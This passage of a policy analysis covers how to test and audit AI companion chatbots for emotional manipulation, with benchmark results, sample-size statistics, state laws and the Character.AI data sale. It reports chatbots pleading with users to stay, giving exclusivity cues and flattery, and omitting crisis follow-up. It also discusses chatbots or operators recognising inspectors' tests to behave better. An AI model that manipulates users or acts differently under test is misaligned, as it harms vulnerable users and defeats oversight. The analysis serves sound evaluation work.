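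SHIELD is a supervisory model that checks a chatbot's replies for problems such as over-attachment, manipulation and encouragement of isolation. In *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (2025) sent 100 prompts to five models, and a researcher with experience as a psychotherapist judged 10% to 16% of each model's replies inappropriate. SHIELD flagged 38 of the 64 inappropriate replies and wrongly flagged 22 of the 433 appropriate ones. Llama Guard 4, a general safety filter, flagged none of the inappropriate replies. The researchers designed SHIELD to detect patterns that develop over weeks, but they tested it on single exchanges, which they acknowledge is a poor test of that ability.

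### Longer conversations

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) measured 14 human-like behaviours, including expressions of empathy and claims to have feelings or a body. A simulated user had 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models from 2024. All four models mainly showed relationship-building behaviour, such as validating the user's feelings, and did so most often when the user wanted friendship or life coaching. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn.

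In CompanionSafe, Liao and colleagues had ten newer models play companions in 1,300 settings, with conversations of one, three, five or seven turns. The average share of unsafe conversations rose from 9.8% with one turn to 28.1% with seven. At seven turns, GPT-5.6 Luna had the lowest rate, 5.4%, and Qwen3-32B had the highest, 57.9%. Of the seven-turn conversations that became unsafe, 84% were still safe after the first reply, so testing only the first reply would have missed most of the failures.

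A longer conversation gives a model more chances to fail, so these results do not show that the models' replies got worse as the conversations went on. If each reply independently had a 9.8% chance of being unsafe, 51% of seven-turn conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, well above the 28.1% that Liao and colleagues observed.

To find out whether conversation history itself affects a chatbot's replies, researchers have to vary the history and keep the latest message comparable. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) did this with four models. It compared their replies to equally personal messages from simulated users who had either opened up gradually or confided painful feelings from the start.

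The replies differed, particularly in whether the model accepted or challenged the user's view of the situation. The difference depended more on how much the user had confided in total than on the order in which they confided it. When users returned to lighter subjects after a painful one, most of the initial differences were smaller but still detectable four turns later. This is direct evidence that earlier conversation can change how a chatbot treats a message, so a chatbot that scores well on isolated prompts may not do as well in a long relationship.

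*CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 chatbots in conversations of up to 20 turns. Its simulated user reveals more when a chatbot shows real understanding and withdraws when the chatbot lectures or rushes. In one example, the user is a woman who is afraid of getting married. She closes up when a reply warmly calls her fear normal and predicts a happy marriage, but says more when a reply recognises her fear of losing control of her life. Chatbots built for role-play ranked near the bottom, and the most common failure was warmth without real support. A test that equated warmth with either manipulation or good care would miss this problem.

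### Tests that span sessions

Min and colleagues tested an assistant based on Gemma 4, an open-weight model, over 60 sessions with each simulated user. Except in control runs, the user went through a crisis after the first 30 sessions, involving suicidal thoughts, self-harm or anxiety. Some users never mentioned the crisis again, while others returned to it up to three times. The researchers made 1,584 versions of the 22 people by varying their manner and knowledge of health, and ran 14,256 simulations in all.

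Researchers checked whether the assistant's advice suited the simulated user's stage of recovery. In conversations about a crisis, 7.4% of the assistant's advice came too early, compared with 2.3% in calm stretches of the same simulations. Premature advice was most common when the user's recovery had stalled.

The assistant's omissions were a bigger problem than what it said. Only 1.8% of sessions contained anything that the clinicians' guide classed as unproductive. But when users did not bring up the crisis again, support the clinicians expected was missing in 59% of sessions for suicidal thoughts, 61% for self-harm and 83% for anxiety. Most often, the assistant failed to follow up or suggest a plan. A rule about individual outputs is poorly suited to such omissions because no single message is wrong.

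The study tested one assistant, with a memory the researchers had built, and examined mental health advice rather than pleas to stay or exclusivity cues. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) covers far more sessions, up to 1,991 per simulated user, but tests whether an assistant remembers and forgets facts correctly.

None of these instruments measures emotional pressure from a live companion app over several weeks, the measurement a regulator would most need to enforce the new laws. An inspector could build such a test from existing parts by combining Min and colleagues' recurring users, the phones that Rauh and colleagues used, and the farewells that De Freitas and colleagues sent to companion apps.

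| Test | Length | Models or chatbots tested | Who labelled the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DarkBench, Kran and colleagues | 1 turn | 14 | Three judge models, with overall agreement with people of 0.70 to 0.75 |
| INTIMA, Kaffee and colleagues | 1 turn | 4 | One judge model |
| SHIELD, Ben-Zion and colleagues | 1 turn | 5 | One researcher with experience as a psychotherapist |
| AnthroBench, Ibrahim and colleagues | 5 turns | 4 | Three judge models, which agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other |
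| CompanionSafe, Liao and colleagues | 1 to 7 turns | 10 | One judge model, with agreement with people of 0.95 |
| CompanionBench, Liu and colleagues | 20 turns | 28 | Three judge models |
| CARE, Min and colleagues | 60 sessions | 1 | Automated labelling, with criteria developed with clinicians |

The agreement figures are values of kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### How many sessions are enough?

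A rare behaviour can easily escape a short test. If 2% of a chatbot's messages contain an exclusivity cue and the messages are independent, the chance of seeing at least one cue in *n* messages is

1 − (1 − 0.02)^*n*

This gives 18% for ten messages and 64% for 50. Testers can therefore learn little about how often the chatbot produces cues from seeing a single one in a long test, and almost nothing from seeing none in ten messages.

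To compare Ines with her control, the inspector has to estimate two rates. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of sessions that contain a cue, the number of sessions needed for each profile is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm in either direction to 5% when there is no difference. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the expected size. Telling a 2% rate from a 4% rate takes about 1,140 sessions per profile. At one session a night, a single account would need more than three years, so the inspector might instead run 38 accounts per profile for 30 nights.

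Large differences are much easier to detect. A few dozen sessions per app would be enough to tell a rate of 2% from one of 30%, which is about how often Replika gave manipulative replies to test farewells.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used ten trials for each combination of user profile, platform and stage of crisis. Some companions gave highly harmful responses in all ten trials, which implies a true rate of at least about 69%, allowing for chance. A result of three in ten, however, is compatible with any rate from about 7% to 65%. Ten trials can therefore identify a very bad product, but they are too few to rank products reliably or show that one is safe.

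### Why fifty messages are not fifty independent tests

Messages in the same conversation share a topic, a user and a set of instructions. The model also reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, so it may continue in the same style. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test, human-like behaviour in one reply made such behaviour more likely in the next.

This clustering can greatly change the calculation. Suppose again that 2% of messages contain an exclusivity cue, but all the cues occur in one conversation out of ten, where every fifth message contains one on average. Only about 10% of 50-message conversations would then contain a cue, instead of 64%, but users in those conversations would see about ten each.

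Clustering also means that each extra message adds less information. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the required sample by

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

where *m* is the number of messages per conversation and *ρ* measures how alike they are, from 0 for independent messages to 1 for identical results. In this example *ρ* is about 0.18, so the multiplier is 10. Fifty messages from one conversation provide only about as much information as five independent messages.

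Sessions with the same account also tend to resemble one another, especially when memory is on. If the correlation between them, *ρ*, is only 0.05 across 30 sessions, the inspector needs about 2,800 sessions for each profile instead of 1,140, or 94 accounts instead of 38. Nobody knows *ρ* in advance, so the inspector should estimate it with a small pilot test.

Min and colleagues had 14,256 simulations of only 22 people, so they analysed the results by person. Comparing each person with the same person in calmer conversations made the small group more useful. For all 22, the assistant gave premature advice less often in the calmer conversations. Running more simulations of the same people would make each person's result more precise, but it would not show how the assistant treats other kinds of people.

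### Do simulated users behave like people?

Min and colleagues mixed real messages with simulated ones and asked reviewers whether each was faithful to the user's profile. The reviewers judged 88.0% of the real messages and 87.9% of the simulated ones faithful. This is a good result for individual messages, but it does not show that a simulated person would make the same choices as the real one over 60 sessions.

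Ibrahim and colleagues' simulated user scored 4.46 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 3.47 for the chatbots it talked to. However, seeming more human than a chatbot is easier than resembling a person.

Simulated users may confide too readily. When Liu and colleagues prepared real conversations for training their simulator, they found that only 2.28% of user turns contained deep disclosure prompted by a good reply. They had to add invented examples to teach the simulator to open up, and these made up most of the deep disclosure it learned from. Training on real conversations evidently helped the simulator predict messages from real users it had not seen. Its perplexity, a score that is lower when predictions are better, fell from 40.6 to 17.4.

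The relationship between user and chatbot is harder to simulate. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed 24 people through ten daily sessions with a voice agent that had memory. People who felt that the agent remembered them tended to disclose more in the next session. A simulated user will do the same only if its training or instructions lead it to, so the designer's assumptions about relationships can influence the test results.

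The choice of simulator also affects the failure rate. Liao and colleagues told their simulated user which harm to probe for, and used Gemini 3.8 Flash to play it because that model provoked the most unsafe behaviour. These choices suit a stress test, but the 28.1% failure rate does not measure the risk to an ordinary user.

Researchers can check whether their conclusions depend on the simulator by repeating part of the test with another one. When Ibrahim and colleagues did this, the order of the main behaviours stayed the same. If one app sends pleading messages more often than another across several kinds of simulated user, an inspector can be more confident in that finding.

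### When the judge is wrong

A model used to judge chatbot replies can agree with people at a high rate and still be a poor judge. When Kran and colleagues compared Gemini 1.5 Pro with human annotators on sycophancy, the two agreed on 89% of replies, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. Most replies were not sycophantic, so a judge could agree with the annotators most of the time by almost never labeling a reply sycophantic.

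Errors also make real differences harder to detect. A judge with SHIELD's error rates would catch about 59% of sessions with a cue and wrongly flag about 5% of the others, so true rates of 2% and 4% would appear as 6.2% and 7.3%. Telling them apart would take about 8,300 independent sessions per profile instead of 1,140. Improving the judge may therefore take fewer resources than running more conversations.

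Those figures assume that the judge makes the same errors with every chatbot, but it may not. In Kran and colleagues' test, Gemini rated its own family of models as less biased towards their maker's brand than the other judges did. Liu and colleagues used judge models from three companies and corrected statistically for differences in strictness. An inspector should also have people label a random sample of sessions from each product, including sessions that the judge passed, because checking only flagged sessions would not reveal what the judge missed.

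### Changing products and recognisable tests

An operator can update a chatbot halfway through a 30-day test. If Ines and her control run on the same days, the update affects both, and the comparison between them is still fair. But the overall rate may describe a version of the chatbot that no longer exists. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* covers one platform at one point in time, so it has this limitation. The inspector should record the dates and versions, and repeat a small part of the test after each major update.

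A model may also behave better if it recognises a test. Liao and colleagues did not tell the models playing companions which harm was being tested, but the conversation can reveal that it is a test. Few real users spend seven turns steadily pushing a companion towards one kind of misconduct. An operator could also program its software to recognise inspectors' accounts, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise emissions tests. The accounts would be harder to spot if they were several months old and inspectors used them at irregular hours, mostly to discuss ordinary subjects. If the operator's real conversations show much more pressure than the test did, the inspector has reason to distrust the test.

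### Why a simulation cannot measure dependence

In the classroom simulation, which ran for up to 50 simulated days, a language model adjusted each student's scores for stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI after every consultation. But a fixed text about dependence triggered repeated consultations, so the design helped produce the outcome it was supposed to measure. According to the study, none of its numbers measure effects on people.

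A simulation is better at proving how a chatbot behaves than how it affects people, so it would help a prosecutor in Washington more than a regulator enforcing the proposed EU ban. The regulator would also need evidence from real users, because a simulated user like Ines can't actually lose sleep or stop calling her sister.

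## Auditing real conversations after release

An auditor can use a simulated user to test how a chatbot responds when someone says goodbye, but needs the operator's records to find out how many real people stay up late because of that response. Other records, such as inquests and clinical notes, rarely help because they seldom mention a person's earlier conversations with AI, as Fraser and colleagues point out.

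### What only the operator has

Conversation histories show which users receive emotional pressure and for how long. If an app pleads with users to stay after 30% of goodbyes, every user might get a plea on three nights in ten, or three users in ten might get one every night. The second case is more worrying, but the overall rate is the same, so auditors need histories linked to accounts to tell the two apart.

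The operator also knows why its software sent a notification. A phone records that a message arrived at nine on Sunday evening, but the operator's records may show that the software sent it then because the user usually replies at that hour.

Product experiments could be the most valuable records. Operators often give randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a feature and compare how long they stay. Random assignment avoids the reverse causation that weakens surveys, and the groups can be enormous. With a million users in each group, an operator could easily detect whether a warmer version raised the share showing heightened attachment from 0.15% to 0.18%, a difference far too small for the academic trials to detect. But a company won't learn whether users became lonelier if it measures only time spent and return visits.

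Finally, an auditor needs the measures that the company uses to train its chatbot. Shi and colleagues argue that rewarding engagement pushes systems to be sycophantic and to try to retain users. An auditor could test part of this claim without reading any user's messages. The auditor would write pairs of replies to the same goodbye, one friendly and one pleading with the user to stay, and have the company's reward model score both. If the pleas usually scored higher, training would be encouraging them. Shapira and colleagues did much the same for factual errors, but they had to use public reward models.

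### Figures that companies choose to publish

OpenAI already monitors its chatbot's replies for emotional reliance, but it has announced only the percentage by which undesirable replies fell, not the underlying rates. Fraser and colleagues judge that the company's self-regulation provides little accountability or transparency.

A company that publishes figures voluntarily can change its definitions or stop publishing when the results get worse. A regulator needs a rate with a fixed definition, along with the number of conversations it is based on.

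### Colorado's proposed annual report

Colorado may soon require figures of this kind for suicide risk. The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would take effect on 1 January 2027. The department scheduled a hearing on the draft for 26 October, according to its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

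Each year, an operator would report its total number of conversations, how many times it referred users to crisis services, and what share of those referrals were in response to genuine signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The figures could not identify anyone. The department could ask for the underlying records or a demonstration, and the operator would have 30 days to comply.

The total number of conversations matters because 5,000 referrals would be a lot for 100,000 conversations and very few for 100 million. The accuracy figure is easier to misread because it leaves out the cases an operator missed. Suppose two operators each have 10,000 conversations that involve a real risk. One makes referrals in 9,000 of them and in 3,000 harmless conversations, so its accuracy is 75%. The other makes referrals in only the 1,000 most obvious cases and in ten harmless conversations, so its accuracy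 is 99% even though it missed 9,000 cases. The draft requires operators to explain how they find missed cases but lets them choose their own measures. A standard estimate of missed cases would make the reports much more informative.

The draft requires less about emotional dependence. Operators would have to describe how they protect minors, including from risks that "accumulate over time", but would not have to count how often a chatbot pleads with users or suggests that their relationship is exclusive. The department would consider testing and monitoring for such behaviour when deciding whether an operator's safeguards were reasonable. One of its examples is a chatbot that expresses loneliness or guilt to keep a minor talking. An operator might therefore need to measure this behaviour to show that its safeguards were reasonable, but nobody outside the company would routinely see the results.

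Under the draft's rules on reminders, a continuous interaction can include pauses and extend across several threads or chatbot characters. Closing the app for five minutes would not necessarily restart the reminder timer, though the draft does not specify how long a pause can last. The timetable contains a mistake, since the first report is due on 1 July 2027 but has to cover all of 2027.

California's SB 243 requires a narrower annual report starting in July 2027. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, operators will send it to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data.

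### Demands for documents and lawsuits

A regulator with investigative powers can ask for more than an annual report contains. The FTC used such powers in its 2025 inquiry into seven chatbot companies. They let the agency obtain internal documents, but it has to know what to ask for, and the public may never see the answers.

Lawsuits can reveal more about individual users. The Raine family's complaint, for example, cites moderation flags that an ordinary user would not see in the chat. But such cases are not a representative sample, and a settlement like Garcia's can end one before all the evidence comes out.

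### California's audits

SB 1119 is the strongest of these laws on independent audits. The enacted text published by CalMatters requires an operator that admits children to have its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a chatbot if that is later. The operator must then have an audit every two years, and also before releasing any major change that its own assessment shows would increase the risk to children.

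The auditor gets access to "all documentation reasonably necessary" and reports whether the operator has followed its policies, what it tested and where it departed from the law. The act does not mention conversation logs. An auditor could argue that logs are necessary documentation, but could also complete the audit using only policies and test results. If the operator had never tested how its chatbot responds when users say goodbye, the auditor might find no problems in the documents and miss the chatbot's pleas for users to stay.

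The audit requirement does little for adults. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that an operator that identifies and excludes minors only has to check ages and publish how it does so. A companion app for adults therefore needs no audit, even if its users are very lonely.

### Researchers and donated conversations

The June 2026 draft of SB 1119 would have let qualified researchers study anonymised, aggregated audit data. It would also have let the attorney general share audit reports with them in confidence. The legislature removed both provisions, so the enacted law gives researchers no access beyond the summaries that operators must publish.

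In Europe, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Most companion apps would not qualify, because private conversations do not normally make a service an online platform. Size is also an obstacle. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) reports a court filing that put Character.AI's monthly users at more than 20 million. A general-purpose chatbot that searches the web could more plausibly count as a search engine, but researchers might then receive data only about searches, not about emotional conversations.

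Users can give researchers their own chat histories instead. The 19 people in Moore and colleagues' study of delusional spirals did so, as did the 22 adults whose histories Min and colleagues turned into simulated users. Donors can share the record of a whole relationship with a chatbot without the operator's permission. They usually cannot supply the operator's risk scores, the reasons for its notifications or the product experiments it had placed them in. People also tend to donate after something has gone wrong, which makes it hard to tell what is typical.

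### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, including conversations that continue for months, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. These records would be excellent evidence for an auditor, but the company put them up for sale in late 2026.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) reports that the US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcies, wanted a privacy ombudsman to advise the court, as did 39 states and Washington, DC. The company argued that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer of user data, and the judge encouraged it to consider an ombudsman but did not require one. The states also set nine conditions for handling the data, but the draft sale contract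 included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

By late November, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of Character.AI users' data. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that the sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The buyer would receive the chats along with users' profiles, their IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Some people had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. According to the states, the buyer would not have to follow the old privacy policy or honour requests to delete data.

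*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company less than three weeks old, won with a bid of over $32 million. Character.AI said it would not transfer minors' accounts and data. That meets the most serious objection, but about 19 million American accounts remain in the sale. The sale still needs court approval, and The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that the states are still resisting it.

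The risk scores show how safety monitoring can create its own privacy risk. An auditor would want them as evidence of what the company knew about its users, but an unscrupulous buyer could use them to find people in distress. A law that requires operators to detect emotional dependence will produce more such records, so it should also forbid selling them or using them for anything except protecting users and checking compliance. From July 2027, SB 1119 will ban the sale of children's personal information from chatbots, but it has no similar ban for adults who have passed an age check.

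### When deletion removes the evidence

If Character.AI had deleted every chat after two days, there would have been far less chat data to sell, but also less evidence for bereaved families and state prosecutors.

The 48-hour deletion rule in the June draft of SB 1119 would have created this problem. The invented app pleads with a 13-year-old on 90 nights out of 300. If those nights were random, an inspector with only the last two nights' conversations would have a 49% chance of finding no plea. The inspector could still measure the overall rate by checking many children on the same night, but could not tell whether the same children were receiving pleas week after week, or whether they were staying longer each time.

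The enacted law's duty to preserve conversations solves only part of this problem, because it begins only after a crisis and covers only records that indicate self-harm or a risk of it. The earlier months of affectionate conversation were central to Garcia's case, but they may contain no such sign, and the operator may have deleted those records before the duty began.

Colorado's draft is more flexible. By default, a chatbot could not retain a minor's past conversations to personalise later ones, but the operator could keep data for the minimum period that a legal, regulatory or safety obligation requires. An operator could use a loosely worded safety obligation to justify keeping almost everything, so the rules should specify which data operators may keep and for how long.

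A better compromise would be for the operator's software to count the goodbyes and the re-engagement prompts that followed them when each conversation ends, and then delete the text. A record of "300 goodbyes, 90 prompts" reveals very little about what a child confided. But nobody could recount the prompts if the software misclassified them, so the operator would also have to keep some complete conversations for checking.

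### Ways to limit what auditors see

Aggregate statistics protect privacy well if the groups are large. Small groups need more care, because a table of 13-year-olds in one town who discussed suicide might describe a single child. The statistics should include the spread as well as the average, for instance the share of accounts that received at least five re-engagement prompts in a month.

An auditor can also have its program run on the operator's servers and receive only the totals. OpenAI's own study of emotional conversations worked in much the same way. An outside auditor would have to make sure that the operator had not left out inconvenient records. One way is to secretly create test accounts, keep a private copy of their conversations, and check that the operator's data includes them accurately.

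Short retention with random sampling would reduce the amount of intimate material at risk. The sample should consist of whole accounts, because scattered messages cannot show a pattern. If an operator had 2.1 million minors' accounts and kept full records for one in 1,000, the auditor would have 2,100 accounts. That is enough to estimate a 5% rate to within about one percentage point, but too few for rare harms, since a problem affecting 0.15% of users would appear in about three accounts. The operator would have to tell users about the sampling and ideally let them refuse.

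The best way to study dependence is a consent panel, in which people agree beforehand to share their conversations and answer regular questions about sleep, loneliness and time with friends. Researchers could then see whether the conversations or the answers changed first. However, the most secretive or distressed users are probably the least likely to join, and teenagers may stop confiding in a chatbot if a parent has to approve the study. Users also discuss friends and relatives who have not consented, so researchers would need to remove identifying details.

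### A checkable standard for goodbyes

A regulator could begin by measuring the share of goodbyes that a chatbot answers with a re-engagement prompt. This behaviour is easy to define, and users have little reason to want it. Washington's law and Colorado's draft both identify appeals to loneliness or guilt as a concern, but the measure should also include hints that the chatbot has one more thing to say, since these kept people longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

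A goodbye would be any message in which the user says they intend to stop talking now. A prompt to keep talking would count if it appeared in either of the chatbot's next two replies or in a notification within the following hour. Operators would publish the number of goodbyes and the share followed by a prompt, separately for adults and minors. They would also publish the share of accounts that received five or more prompts in a month. The limits of two replies, one hour and five prompts are a starting point, and a regulator should adjust them after a trial.

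Operators could lower the published rate without becoming less manipulative, so the standard needs checks:

| Way to lower the rate | Check |
|---|---|
| Count "thanks" as a goodbye | People review a random sample of the messages counted as goodbyes |
| Ignore indirect goodbyes, such as "I should sleep" | People review the last messages in a random sample of conversations |
| Delay the plea until a later notification | The operator also reports how many notifications it sends in the day after a goodbye |
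| Label ordinary conversations as crises, so that they do not count | People review a sample of the exclusions |

Counting other messages as goodbyes could greatly lower an app's measured rate of prompts after goodbyes. An app that sends 300 prompts after 1,000 real goodbyes has a rate of 30%. If its software also counts 9,000 thank-you messages as goodbyes, and the chatbot answers those without a prompt, the rate falls to 3%.

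The exclusion for crises is necessary because "goodbye" can be a suicidal message. A chatbot should then try to keep the person talking and offer a crisis line, and a standard that penalised this could lead to deaths. The standard should also allow a chatbot to finish an answer or remind someone to save a document. Role-play needs an exception too, for when the user's character leaves a scene but the user means to stay in the app. Reviewers can usually recognise these cases by reading the surrounding messages, which is another reason to keep a sample of full conversations.

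A limit of about 2% on manipulative replies looks achievable. The wellbeing app Flourish produced none in De Freitas and colleagues' 200 test farewells, which suggests a true rate below about 1.5% in short conversations of that kind. Manipulation may be harder to control in longer relationships, so regulators could collect a year of figures before setting a binding limit.

They would also have to correct for the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flags 2% of harmless farewells, a perfectly polite chatbot would appear to be at the limit. With *s* as the share of real prompts that the classifier catches and *f* as the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the corrected rate is

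(flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If *s* is 80%, *f* is 2% and the classifier flags 3.6% of replies, the true rate is about 2%. The auditor can estimate *s* and *f* from the replies that people have reviewed.

Even an accurate rate would cover only part of the problem, because most of the conversations in De Freitas and colleagues' data contained no farewell. An operator could also comply with the standard while its chatbot flattered users or confirmed their suspicions for hours. Those behaviours are harder to count without penalising deserved praise or sympathy, so testing and consent panels suit them better than a fixed limit.

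### Independence, confidentiality and cost

SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and which one applies depends on whether another bill, AB 1405, takes effect by 1 January 2027. One version requires an external auditor with no financial interest in the operator and forbids payment that depends on the result. The lead auditor must certify the findings under penalty of perjury. The other version omits these rules, presumably because AB 1405 would deal with auditors separately.

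Even under the stricter version, the operator chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope for repeat business. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning auditors and charging operators a fee. The operator may also restrict note-taking and copying, and require the auditor to work on its premises. Those limits are sensible when the auditor is reading children's conversations, but an operator could use them to make its reward model or experiments hard to examine.

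The operator sends the attorney general a summary of the report, and one of the operator's officers confirms that the summary is accurate, though not under penalty of perjury. The attorney general can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator may redact trade secrets and private information. This is weak because the cause for concern may appear only in the full report. Sending the report to the attorney general in confidence, as the June draft required, would solve the problem without exposing users or trade secrets to the public.

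Cost is a reasonable concern for small companies. The American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. The enacted law lets an operator use one audit for several comparable chatbots, or reuse an audit from another law with a similar scope. Until 2032, it also exempts operators with annual revenue below $500 million.

That exemption is too broad, because a company can have many young users and little revenue. Character.AI had over 2.1 million accounts belonging to American minors, but the winning bid for its platform was only about $32 million, so its revenue was almost certainly far below the threshold. A threshold based on user numbers would suit the risk better. Under Colorado's draft, operators would already report their size in five tiers, from fewer than 500,000 monthly users to more than 10 million. Small operators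 could publish the goodbye rate using free software from the regulator, while those in the higher tiers paid for full audits.
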